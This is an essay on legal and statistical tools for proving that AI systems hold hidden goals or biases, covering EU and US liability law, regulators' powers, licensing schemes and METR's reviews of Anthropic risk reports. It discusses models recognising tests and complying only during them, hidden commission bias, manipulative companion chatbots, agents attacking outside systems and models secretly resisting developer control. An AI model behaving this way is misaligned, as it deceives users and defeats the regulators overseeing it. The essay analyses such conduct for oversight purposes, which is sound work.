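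The FTC did not need to know how the detector worked. It also would not need to know how a travel assistant worked if the developer advertised it as "never influenced by commissions". If the developer had never tested whether commissions affected the recommendations, the FTC could win without proving that they did. The developer could easily get the evidence by comparing the assistant's recommendations on requests that differ only in the commissions offered.

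EU consumer law reaches a similar result, but at a later stage. Under Article 12 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader needs evidence for its claims only when a court or authority asks for it, not when it advertises. An EU trader that runs its first test after such a request may therefore still win, whereas an American advertiser that does the same may already have broken the law.

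Both rules apply only when a developer makes a claim that can be tested. They don't cover a developer that never mentions commissions, or one that says only that its assistant is "delightful." Strict substantiation rules may even encourage companies to say less about how their systems choose.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies even if the company made no claims about its product. It counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

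Suppose a user's depression gets much worse after months of long nightly conversations with a companion chatbot. She alleges that the chatbot learned to keep people talking and discouraged her from seeing friends.

She starts with her own conversations and a medical report. Under Article 9, if these make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That might include the records of what the training rewarded and any tests on vulnerable users. The court can also order the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so raw logs may not be enough. If the developer shows that it needs her other medical records to defend itself, she may also have to disclose those.

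Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that she must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- She proves that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- She proves that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

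A further presumption is meant for complicated products. If a claimant still has excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. It isn't obvious how this differs from the ordinary civil standard in countries where "likely" already means "more likely than not". The presumption probably helps most in civil-law countries where judges expect to be firmly persuaded.

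The developer can rebut every one of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer that says no available test could have found the learned goal will probably rely on this defence. It would have to prove this itself, whereas in a negligence case the claimant would usually have to prove that a careful developer would have found the goal.

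These presumptions have some precedent. Mondaq's *Defective by design* cites two rulings of the EU Court of Justice. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty, because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate. In 2017 it allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions in vaccine cases, even without a scientific consensus. The National Law Review quotes the directive's stated reason for easing the burden, which is that manufacturers are "better informed than the injured person".

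The directive compensates people for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not punish deception, so the traveller who overpaid €20 for a hotel room gets nothing, however much about the ranking was concealed. A court can also award the chatbot's user damages without deciding what the chatbot's goal was, because a presumed defect is enough.

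A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of that gap. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims and was not limited to physical products or physical harm. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the company ignored the order, according to cep's *AI Liability*, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. A claimant who had shown fault would also have had help proving causation.

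The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025)). It formally withdrew it that October (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). People who lose money because of a biased system but suffer no injury or damage therefore depend mostly on consumer law, competition law, contracts and national rules on fault.

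### The AI Office's powers

A regulator with strong investigative powers needs presumptions less, because it can obtain the evidence itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information and documents, access and evaluate models, and require providers to reduce risks. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

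The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the kinds of access the Commission may request. These include access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission may also ask to inspect and alter the model's internal state during a conversation, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. In Anthropic's planted-goal audit, only the teams with the weights and training data found the hidden goal. The regulation's list does not mention training data, but it isn't exhaustive, and the Commission could probably demand such data as information.

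The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This stops a company from studying the tests and preparing the model for them, though the model may still recognise a test.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers the Office's "first tool of choice" and says it keeps its formal powers for cases that these discussions do not resolve. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

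The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside computer systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and it could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

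In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. This seems right, since an office can do little with a power to inspect a model if it lacks the staff and equipment to use it.

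Regulators' powers to compel disclosure are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. To show that a law covers such a model, a regulator may need to know its training compute, capabilities and uses, but it can't compel the company to disclose those facts until it has shown that the law applies. If the model were a public product, users and researchers would supply some of this information.

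Reporting duties also have gaps. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and seems to cover property damage only if it is physical, which would exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission reads the duty more broadly, but its reading isn't binding. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but not another attack in which agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages.

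These powers also exist to check compliance with the Act and investigate large-scale risks. They might help the AI Office investigate a model that secretly resists its developer's control, but they would do less for a hotel guest who thinks an assistant favours one chain.

### An objective or an effect

Legislators can also make it unnecessary to prove the goal. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

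Because of the word "or", an authority can try to prove either the objective or the effect. If it has an internal message in which managers plan to exploit lonely users, it can try to prove the objective. If it has only the records of what happened, it can try to prove the effect, for example by comparing users who got the suspected technique with similar users who did not. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the training code merely maximised satisfaction ratings.

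The word "purposefully", which describes the technique, still seems to require purpose. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. This reading fits the rest of the article, since the ban on effects would achieve little if an authority always had to prove human intent. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and a developer accused of breaking the ban would surely argue that it requires such intent.

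The other conditions keep the ban narrow. Steering a traveller to a room that costs €20 more is unlikely to count as significant harm. A chatbot that persuades a depressed user to stop taking her medicine might well break the ban, whether it had learned to prolong conversations, agree with everything she said or do something nobody has identified.

### Making providers prove compliance

A stronger approach makes a company show that its system meets a requirement before the company can profit from the system. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when this can work if the regulator sees only a limited sample of the system's behaviour. They want a "perfect market outcome", in which every provider that meets the requirement enters the market and every other provider chooses to stay out.

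In this set-up, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that limits what it can earn, depending on how well its system does on the regulator's checks. The regulator designs the licences so that a provider that doesn't comply can't expect to earn back more than the fee under any of them, while one that complies can expect a profit under at least one.

With a pass-or-fail test, the chance that a non-compliant provider passes must not exceed the fee divided by the value of the licence. Otherwise, the provider can expect to profit by applying. Suppose the fee is €15,000 and a licence is worth €250,000. A non-compliant provider with a 10% chance of passing expects to earn €25,000 before the fee, so it has a reason to apply. If its chance is at most 6%, it expects no more than €15,000 and has no reason to apply. The test must not be too strict either, because a compliant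 provider that almost never passes won't apply.

The regulator can also check the system repeatedly and let the provider bet on the results. For example, a travel assistant's recommendations might have to stay the same in more than 90% of matched requests when only the commission changes. The licence's value starts equal to the fee, and the provider chooses how much of it to stake on each check. At one possible stake, a pass raises the licence's value by 5% and a failure cuts it by 45%.

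| Share of recommendations that commission doesn't change | Typical value of the licence after 200 checks |
|---|---|
| 85% | About €1 |
| 90% | About €630 |
| 95% | €250,000 (the maximum) |

The regulator presumes that the provider does not comply, so a lack of strong evidence counts against the provider. The provider does not have to disclose its code. As evidence accumulates, a compliant provider gets richer, while noncompliant providers lose nearly everything.

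Singh and colleagues tried a version on programs that classify photographed birds as land birds or water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so an ordinary program learned to rely heavily on the background. The regulator wanted to exclude programs that did this. A program trained to do well on the unusual photographs reached the maximum licence, while the ordinary one never recovered its fee. The background is like a proxy criterion, so the result is mildly encouraging for cases about hidden favouritism, though the test covered only two programs and a very simple task.

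The main result is that a perfect outcome is possible for a requirement only if mixing non-compliant systems always produces another non-compliant system. In mathematical terms, the set of non-compliant behaviour must be closed and convex. A rule that an assistant must find the best offer at least 80% of the time for German travellers, and also for French ones, does not meet this condition. Mixing a system that falls short only for Germans with one that falls short only for French travellers can produce a system that complies for both.

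| | German travellers | French travellers | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 95% | No |
| A or B, chosen by coin toss for each request | 82.5% | 82.5% | Yes |

The expected value of a licence for the mixture is the average of its expected values for A and B. If the licence is worth less than the fee for both A and B, it is also worth less than the fee for the mixture, even though the mixture complies. The regulator therefore has to either turn away a compliant provider or let in a non-compliant one.

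Singh and colleagues regard mixing the two models as a way round the rule, because neither model has improved. That is debatable, since French and German travellers both get the best offer more than 80% of the time with the mixture. Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also prohibit mixtures, or could apply the rule to a weighted average instead. An average would be enforceable, but model A would then pass with 82.5% while still serving French travellers badly. They acknowledge that a badly chosen substitute could give "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards".

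The scheme also assumes that providers are rational, care about expected profit and know roughly how their own systems behave. The last assumption is doubtful for a learned goal, because a developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that its assistant is neutral. It will then enter the market and discover the mistake by losing money. A more serious problem is that the scheme works only if the checks resemble ordinary use. If the assistant recognises the checks and ignores commissions only during them, the licence grows to its maximum and the scheme rewards the hidden goal.

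### Objections to shifting the burden

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model has no hidden goal. Even after a million tests, a goal could still appear in a situation the developer hasn't tested. A law that required such proof would in effect ban these models. This objection defeats an unlimited burden of proof, but it is much weaker against a limited one, because a developer can prove that commissions changed fewer than 1% of recommendations in a specified test, that it kept its training records, or that it investigated a warning.

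A duty to keep records and run tests also helps when nobody yet knows what to look for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulators who demand strong evidence before they act can make that evidence harder to get, because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The paper therefore recommends that regulation begin with duties that produce evidence. Companies would probably object that courts could later use these records against them. That gives staff a reason to write as little as possible, which is a good reason to specify what the records must contain.

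Companies often overstate trade secrecy as an objection to disclosure. A ranking formula can be valuable, and rivals sometimes sue partly to see it, but this justifies restricting who sees the evidence, not withholding it. The Product Liability Directive lets courts keep trade secrets confidential when a company has to disclose them. Under the Commission's rules for AI Act cases, named outside lawyers and experts can read the full file on condition that they show it to nobody else, not even the client who hired them. The drawback is that an engineer at the accused company may be the only person who would notice that another firm's evidence against it is wrong.

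The presumption of innocence matters most when the result is a punishment. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights allowed presumptions even in criminal cases, but only within reasonable limits that respect the rights of the defence. Fining a company merely because it failed to disprove that its AI system had a hidden goal would probably exceed those limits. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the European Commission can make companies hand over documents and facts in competition cases, but cannot make them admit that they broke the law. Under the same rule, a regulator could ask an AI developer what it rewarded in training, but probably not whether it meant to deceive its users.

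Compensation and licensing raise fewer of these concerns. A presumption of defect moves a loss from an injured person to a company that knows more and can insure against it. Refusing a licence costs a company money but doesn't find it guilty of an offence. Drug makers have long had to prove that their products are safe and effective before selling them.

The cost to small firms is harder to dismiss. A €200,000 audit would take 10% of annual revenue for a company that earns €2 million, but 0.002% for one that earns €10 billion. Singh and colleagues admit that their mechanisms may raise the cost of entry and strengthen well-resourced incumbents. Statistical caution can also keep out providers that comply. In one of their simulations, the permitted gap between two groups was 60 percentage points, but compliant providers with a gap of 50 points stayed out.

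Legislators can reduce the problem by limiting the heaviest duties to the largest companies, as Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act does, but a small developer's chatbot can injure a user as badly as a large one's. For small firms, a regulator could instead write the tests and run them at public expense, and ask the firm only to keep its records and give access to the model.

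## How sure a regulator should be before acting

A regulator who writes and runs the tests herself still has to decide what result is enough to act on. How sure she should be depends mostly on how much harm each possible mistake would do. She could act on a false alarm and cause an innocent company to lose business, or wait until she is certain while a dishonest company carries on.

### The threshold formula

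Suppose she suspects that a travel assistant secretly favours its developer's own hotels, and she is thinking of suspending it. Let p be the probability that her suspicion is true. Suspending an honest assistant would cost C1, and leaving a biased one alone would cost C2. The expected cost of suspending it is then (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of leaving it alone is p × C2. She should suspend it if

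(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which is the same as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If suspending an honest assistant and failing to suspend a biased one would be equally harmful, the regulator should suspend an assistant when the probability that it is biased is above 50%. If failing to suspend a biased one would be three times as harmful, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

Suspending a biased assistant inconveniences the people who use it, so even a correct decision to suspend does some harm. If a suspension does 1 unit of harm whether or not the suspicion is true, and missing a biased assistant does 3 units, the regulator should suspend the assistant only if the probability that it is biased is above 33%.

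A US appeals court used almost the same formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if the probability that refusing is wrong, times the harm that error would cause, exceeds the probability that granting is wrong, times the harm that error would cause. Posner similarly explains the criminal standard as a response to the greater harm of convicting the innocent. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) shows that a juror who convicts above any fixed probability behaves as if she had assigned a weight to each kind of mistake. A tribunal that requires a 75% probability therefore treats a wrongful penalty as three times as bad as a missed violation, even if its members have never compared the two.

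*Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) applies the formula to criminal trials. If a false conviction for murder is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Günther's threshold never falls below 50%, because a false conviction punishes somebody who doesn't deserve it, while a false acquittal punishes nobody. He objects to accounts that allow a lower threshold because a judge could then convict someone she believed was probably innocent. This is a strong objection to convictions and fines at 25%, but a much weaker one to a short suspension, which doesn't declare anyone guilty. Aviation regulators, for example, ground aircraft before they know why one crashed.

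The 91% figure is often linked to the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. But *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) points out that a 91% threshold won't necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The ratio also depends on which cases reach the court. Suppose a court using this threshold hears 100 cases in which guilt is 95% likely and 100 in which it is 50% likely. It convicts about 5 innocent people and acquits about 50 guilty ones, a ratio of ten to one. If it hears only 20 of the weaker cases, it acquits about 10 guilty people, and the ratio is two to one.

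A regulator should also consider how her decisions affect companies that never appear before her. Honest developers may withdraw useful products if they fear a mistaken penalty, and dishonest ones will take more risks if she rarely acts. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, bases its optimal evidence threshold on such effects, and that threshold can differ considerably from the conventional standards.

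### An illustrative audit

Suppose that 5% of travel assistants secretly favour their developers' hotels, and that an audit catches 80% of the biased assistants and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. These figures are invented, and measured error rates vary a great deal depending on how the model acquired the hidden goal. The table shows the results for 1,000 assistants.

| | Biased | Honest | Share that are biased |
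|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by one test | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

After one positive result, the assistant is still probably honest, because honest assistants are so much more common that even a 10% false-positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A biased assistant is eight times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (a likelihood ratio of 8), so each positive result multiplies the odds that the assistant is biased by eight, provided the tests are independent.

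Pieces of evidence often won't be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If one records somebody who merely looks like the defendant, the other probably will too, so the second recording adds little to the first.

Two audits could share a flaw. For example, both might count an assistant as biased when it recommends the developer's hotels because they have better cancellation terms. An honest assistant that fails the first audit for this reason will probably fail the second. If honest assistants that fail the first audit have a 60% chance of failing the second, instead of 10%, both audits flag 57 honest assistants along with the 32 biased ones. The probability that an assistant that fails both is biased is then 36% instead of 77%. If the second audit always repeated the first one's result,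 the probability would stay at 30%. A regulator learns more from a second test that would go wrong for different reasons, such as a search of the training records for what the developer rewarded.

### When nobody knows the numbers

In practice, nobody knows what share of travel assistants are biased. The regulator could base her estimate on all assistants, on those whose developers own hotels, or on those trained on booking records, and each group would give her a different prior (the probability that an assistant is biased, before she sees any test results). She may not know the audit's error rates either.

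One remedy is to repeat the calculation for a sensible range of assumptions, a method the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sensitivity analysis. This table gives the probability of bias after one positive result from an audit that catches 80% of biased assistants.

| False-alarm rate | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 68% | 91% |
| 10% | 7% | 30% | 67% |
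| 25% | 3% | 14% | 44% |

A range from 3% to 91% is a poor estimate, but it is enough to settle some decisions. If the regulator needs a probability of only 2% to open an inquiry and 95% to impose a penalty, she can open the inquiry but not impose the penalty, whichever of these assumptions she uses. A suspension that requires 25% is harder to decide, because six of the nine results are above that threshold and three are below it.

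The burden of proof can settle such a case. If the regulator has the burden, she should suspend the assistant only if every reasonable assumption puts the probability above 25%. If the developer has it, the assistant stays on the market only if every reasonable assumption puts the probability below 25%. The licensing scheme by Singh and colleagues puts the burden on the developer and uses a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. Often, though, the sensible response is to run another test before deciding.

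A probability can also be fragile because evidence is missing. An English court convicted Sally Clark in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. In a later reconstruction described in the encyclopedia, the incriminating medical evidence raised the probability of her guilt from about 8% to 70%. Adding evidence that one of the boys had been ill, which emerged only during the appeal, reduced it to under 0.5%. A regulator who is 70% sure should therefore ask what evidence she hasn't seen. If the developer still holds the training records, she should get them before announcing a finding.

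### One standard or several

The strongest argument for a single civil standard is that a company and its accuser should bear the risk of error equally. A tribunal that always decides for the more probable side also makes the fewest mistakes overall, if its probabilities are accurate. In *Re B* (2008), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that civil courts ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, however serious the allegation.

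A surprising claim can need stronger evidence even when the standard of proof is fixed. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), Lord Hoffmann observed that it would take more cogent evidence to persuade someone that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than that it was an Alsatian. The same standard applies to both animals, but a lioness is much less likely to be there to begin with. On this view, a claim that engineers built a secret bias needs more evidence than a claim that they made a careless mistake only if deliberate bias is rarer than carelessness.

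Others would raise the standard of proof for serious accusations. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state can confine somebody to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. It reasoned that the individual should not bear the risk of error equally with the state when the possible harm to the individual is so much greater. A finding of deliberate deception can ruin a company, which supports a higher standard. But a serious accusation often involves serious harm to the public too, which makes missing a true case worse, so seriousness alone doesn't show whether the standard should be higher or lower.

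It is better to tie the standard of proof to the action the regulator proposes. The same evidence can justify a request for records without justifying a fine. The cost ratios in this table are illustrative, and no court has adopted the percentages.

| Step | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly not acting | Threshold | Existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 to 49 | 2% | US agencies may investigate on suspicion alone |
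| Compel disclosure | 1 to 9 | 10% | EU competition inspections need reasonable grounds for suspicion |
| Restrict temporarily | 1 to 3 | 25% | EU interim measures need a prima facie infringement and urgency |
| Fine | 3 to 1 | 75% | EU courts require a firm conviction that the company broke competition law |
| Convict | 10 to 1 | 91% | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. By that standard, the 5% prior in the audit example would justify opening an inquiry into every travel assistant, which amounts to routine inspection. That is reasonable if the inquiry is inexpensive and kept confidential. The threshold for announcing an inquiry should be higher, because a public accusation can damage a company whatever the outcome, as the lawyer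 quoted about Kakao Mobility complained.

The European Commission needs indications serious enough to support a suspicion before it can order a compulsory inspection, and the courts check that it had them. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled decisions to inspect French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews it based its suspicions on.

Interim measures are probably the most useful precedent for regulating AI systems, because an AI system can affect millions of people before an investigation ends. Article 8 of the EU's Regulation 1/2003 lets the European Commission order them when there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition and a finding of infringement looks justified at first sight (prima facie). The Commission used this power against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, for the first time in 18 years, so the power has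 been less useful in practice than its wording suggests.

The AI Act is less consistent. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no separate evidential test for harsher measures, such as recalling a model. A court would probably supply one, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

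In the audit example, one positive result would justify a temporary restriction, and two independent ones would be just enough to justify a fine. A third would bring the probability to 96%, above the illustrative threshold for a conviction. But the tests measure only what the assistant does, and the prosecution usually has to prove what somebody at the company knew or intended.

A graduated system works only if the regulator correctly judges how much each step harms the developer. A three-month suspension might inconvenience a large developer but bankrupt a small one. For the small developer, it is closer to a severe fine and needs similar proof. The regulator can reduce the harm from a mistake by restricting only the disputed function, setting an early review date and giving the developer a quick way to show that the suspicion is wrong.

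### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

If proof were only a matter of passing a threshold, a court could find someone liable without any evidence about that person. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organiser sues one spectator at random. There is a 50.1% chance that this spectator did not pay, which satisfies the civil standard, but most people think the spectator should win. By the same reasoning, the organiser could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who had paid.

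In another version, a bus injures somebody at night, and the only evidence is that one company runs 80% of the buses in town. A Massachusetts court faced a similar problem in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). The defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on the street, but the court thought this was not enough to show that the bus was the defendant's.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose studies show that 80% of chatbots trained on user ratings flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, and a regulator fines one developer without testing its chatbot. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (Ross, 2024) treats such cases as the central challenge to the view that proof is simply a matter of probability.

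Some statisticians accept the result. According to *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2022), Dennis Lindley used the gatecrasher example to argue that collective liability is sometimes the fairer principle. Courts have occasionally accepted a limited form of collective liability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken to recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share, because the women could not identify which company had made the pills. The ruling divides the cost of an injury among companies that all sold the drug, but it doesn't support punishing one company for what others probably did.

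A more convincing reply is that bare statistics would be the same whether or not the defendant had done anything wrong. The rodeo figures don't change if this spectator bought a ticket, and the 80% doesn't change if this developer was careful. But a test on the developer's own chatbot would probably have come out differently if the chatbot were honest. Regulators also have a practical reason to insist on such a test, because a developer that expects a fine whatever its chatbot does has no reason to make the chatbot honest.

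The threshold formula therefore needs another rule for penalties, which is that a substantial part of the probability must come from evidence about the system in dispute. In the sensitivity table, a 20% prior and a 10% false-alarm rate gave 67% after one positive test. Most of the increase from 30% in the original example comes from an assumption about other assistants. That assumption is a good reason to inspect this system, but not to punish its developer. A developer that refuses to allow a cheap test is in a different position, because the refusal is evidence about that developer.

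### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, argue that judges and juries compare the explanations the parties offer rather than apply probability thresholds. In a civil case, the party with the better explanation wins. In a criminal case, the prosecution wins only if there is no plausible explanation consistent with innocence.

In the Trivago trial, the judge asked which side's account of the fees fitted the evidence, without anyone needing to estimate the prior probability that a hotel website is misleading.

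Comparing whole accounts also avoids a puzzle about claims with several elements, because the judge doesn't have to multiply probabilities. Suppose a claimant shows a 70% probability that an assistant was biased and a 70% probability that its developer's statements were misleading. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 49%, yet courts commonly ask whether she has proved each element. The elements are often connected, though. If proof of bias raises the chance that the statements were misleading to 90%, the combined probability is 63%.

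Comparing explanations also has weaknesses. The best explanation offered may still be a poor one, particularly for an AI model whose behaviour nobody fully understands. If the developer suggests nothing better than a software bug, a regulator might accept that the model had a hidden goal only because the alternative is weaker. The theory also doesn't specify how much better the accusation must be before she suspends a product instead of asking for records, because that depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

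The two approaches work better together. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, so its value depends on which ones the regulator chooses. The audit result was eight times as likely from a biased assistant as from a typical honest one. But if the developer says that its assistant was following an instruction to prefer flexible bookings, and such an assistant would fail the audit 80% of the time, just as a biased one would, the result doesn't favour either explanation. The regulator then needs to test the assistant with requests for which the two explanations predict different answers, as with the airline's chatbot. She can then use the cost formula to decide which step her remaining doubt allows.

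### A best guess about Anthropic's models

A regulator may believe that a claim is probably false without having the evidence to rule it out. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk are a clear example. The risk is far more serious than biased hotel recommendations and includes the possibility that a model might secretly work against its developer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected in its models. Its four arguments drew on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone was supposed to show only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, noted that the company's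 overall rating of misalignment risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one if each could fail without the others failing. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment tests are weaker evidence, and so, probably, is the record of earlier models, which passed similar tests. The four arguments combined may therefore be weaker than four independent ones would be.

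Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess in October that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the conclusions did not change during its review of the text.

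A regulator can consistently believe that a model is probably not misaligned and that a clean audit is weak evidence of this. Suppose the prior probability of misalignment is 5%, and a test catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of others. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 1%. If the test catches only 20% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers it only to about 4.5%, so nearly all the confidence that the model is fine comes from the prior. A low prior based on a model's limited capabilities doesn't carry over to a more capable one. If the more capable model has a prior of 30%, a clean result leaves a probability of about 9% with the better test and 28% with the weaker one.

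In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that report alone, but later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

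How sure a regulator should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a dangerous model would be a thousand times as bad as delaying a safe one, a delay is justified once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%, and a best guess of "low" doesn't show that the probability is below that. But this calculation is least reliable with such extreme numbers, because nobody can measure a 0.1% probability for an event that has never happened, and a regulator could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. The regulator should at least have to describe how the disaster would happen and what evidence would change her mind.

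More evidence would help both sides. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, wants outside investigators to develop and test their own hypotheses and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. This mattered in the October review, where examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

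### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Many politicians and researchers think governments should wait for better evidence before they regulate AI. Casper and colleagues collect several examples. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them against.

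There are good reasons to be cautious about acting. A rule against an imaginary danger can block useful products for years, and legislators rarely repeal such rules quickly. An official who can act on any alarming story also has a great deal of arbitrary power.

Casper and colleagues reply that a lack of recorded harm can be very weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, partly because researchers study what is easy to measure and partly because AI companies fund or employ many of them. They note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. It is fair to criticize that omission,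 but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

Their most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which restrict what a company may do, and process rules, which require it to document, assess or report. They argue that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner. The threshold formula supports this, because an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unnecessary ban, so a legislator needs less evidence to require a report.

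The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, because the article with seventeen authors asked for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, which leaves room for modest duties on weaker evidence. They disagree mainly about how burdensome those duties are and whether they will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring developers to register large models practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, but much less so for all fifteen of the measures they list, which include independent risk assessments. Companies also fear that each report will be used to argue for further restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that if new evidence persuades legislators to go further, the policy is working as it should.

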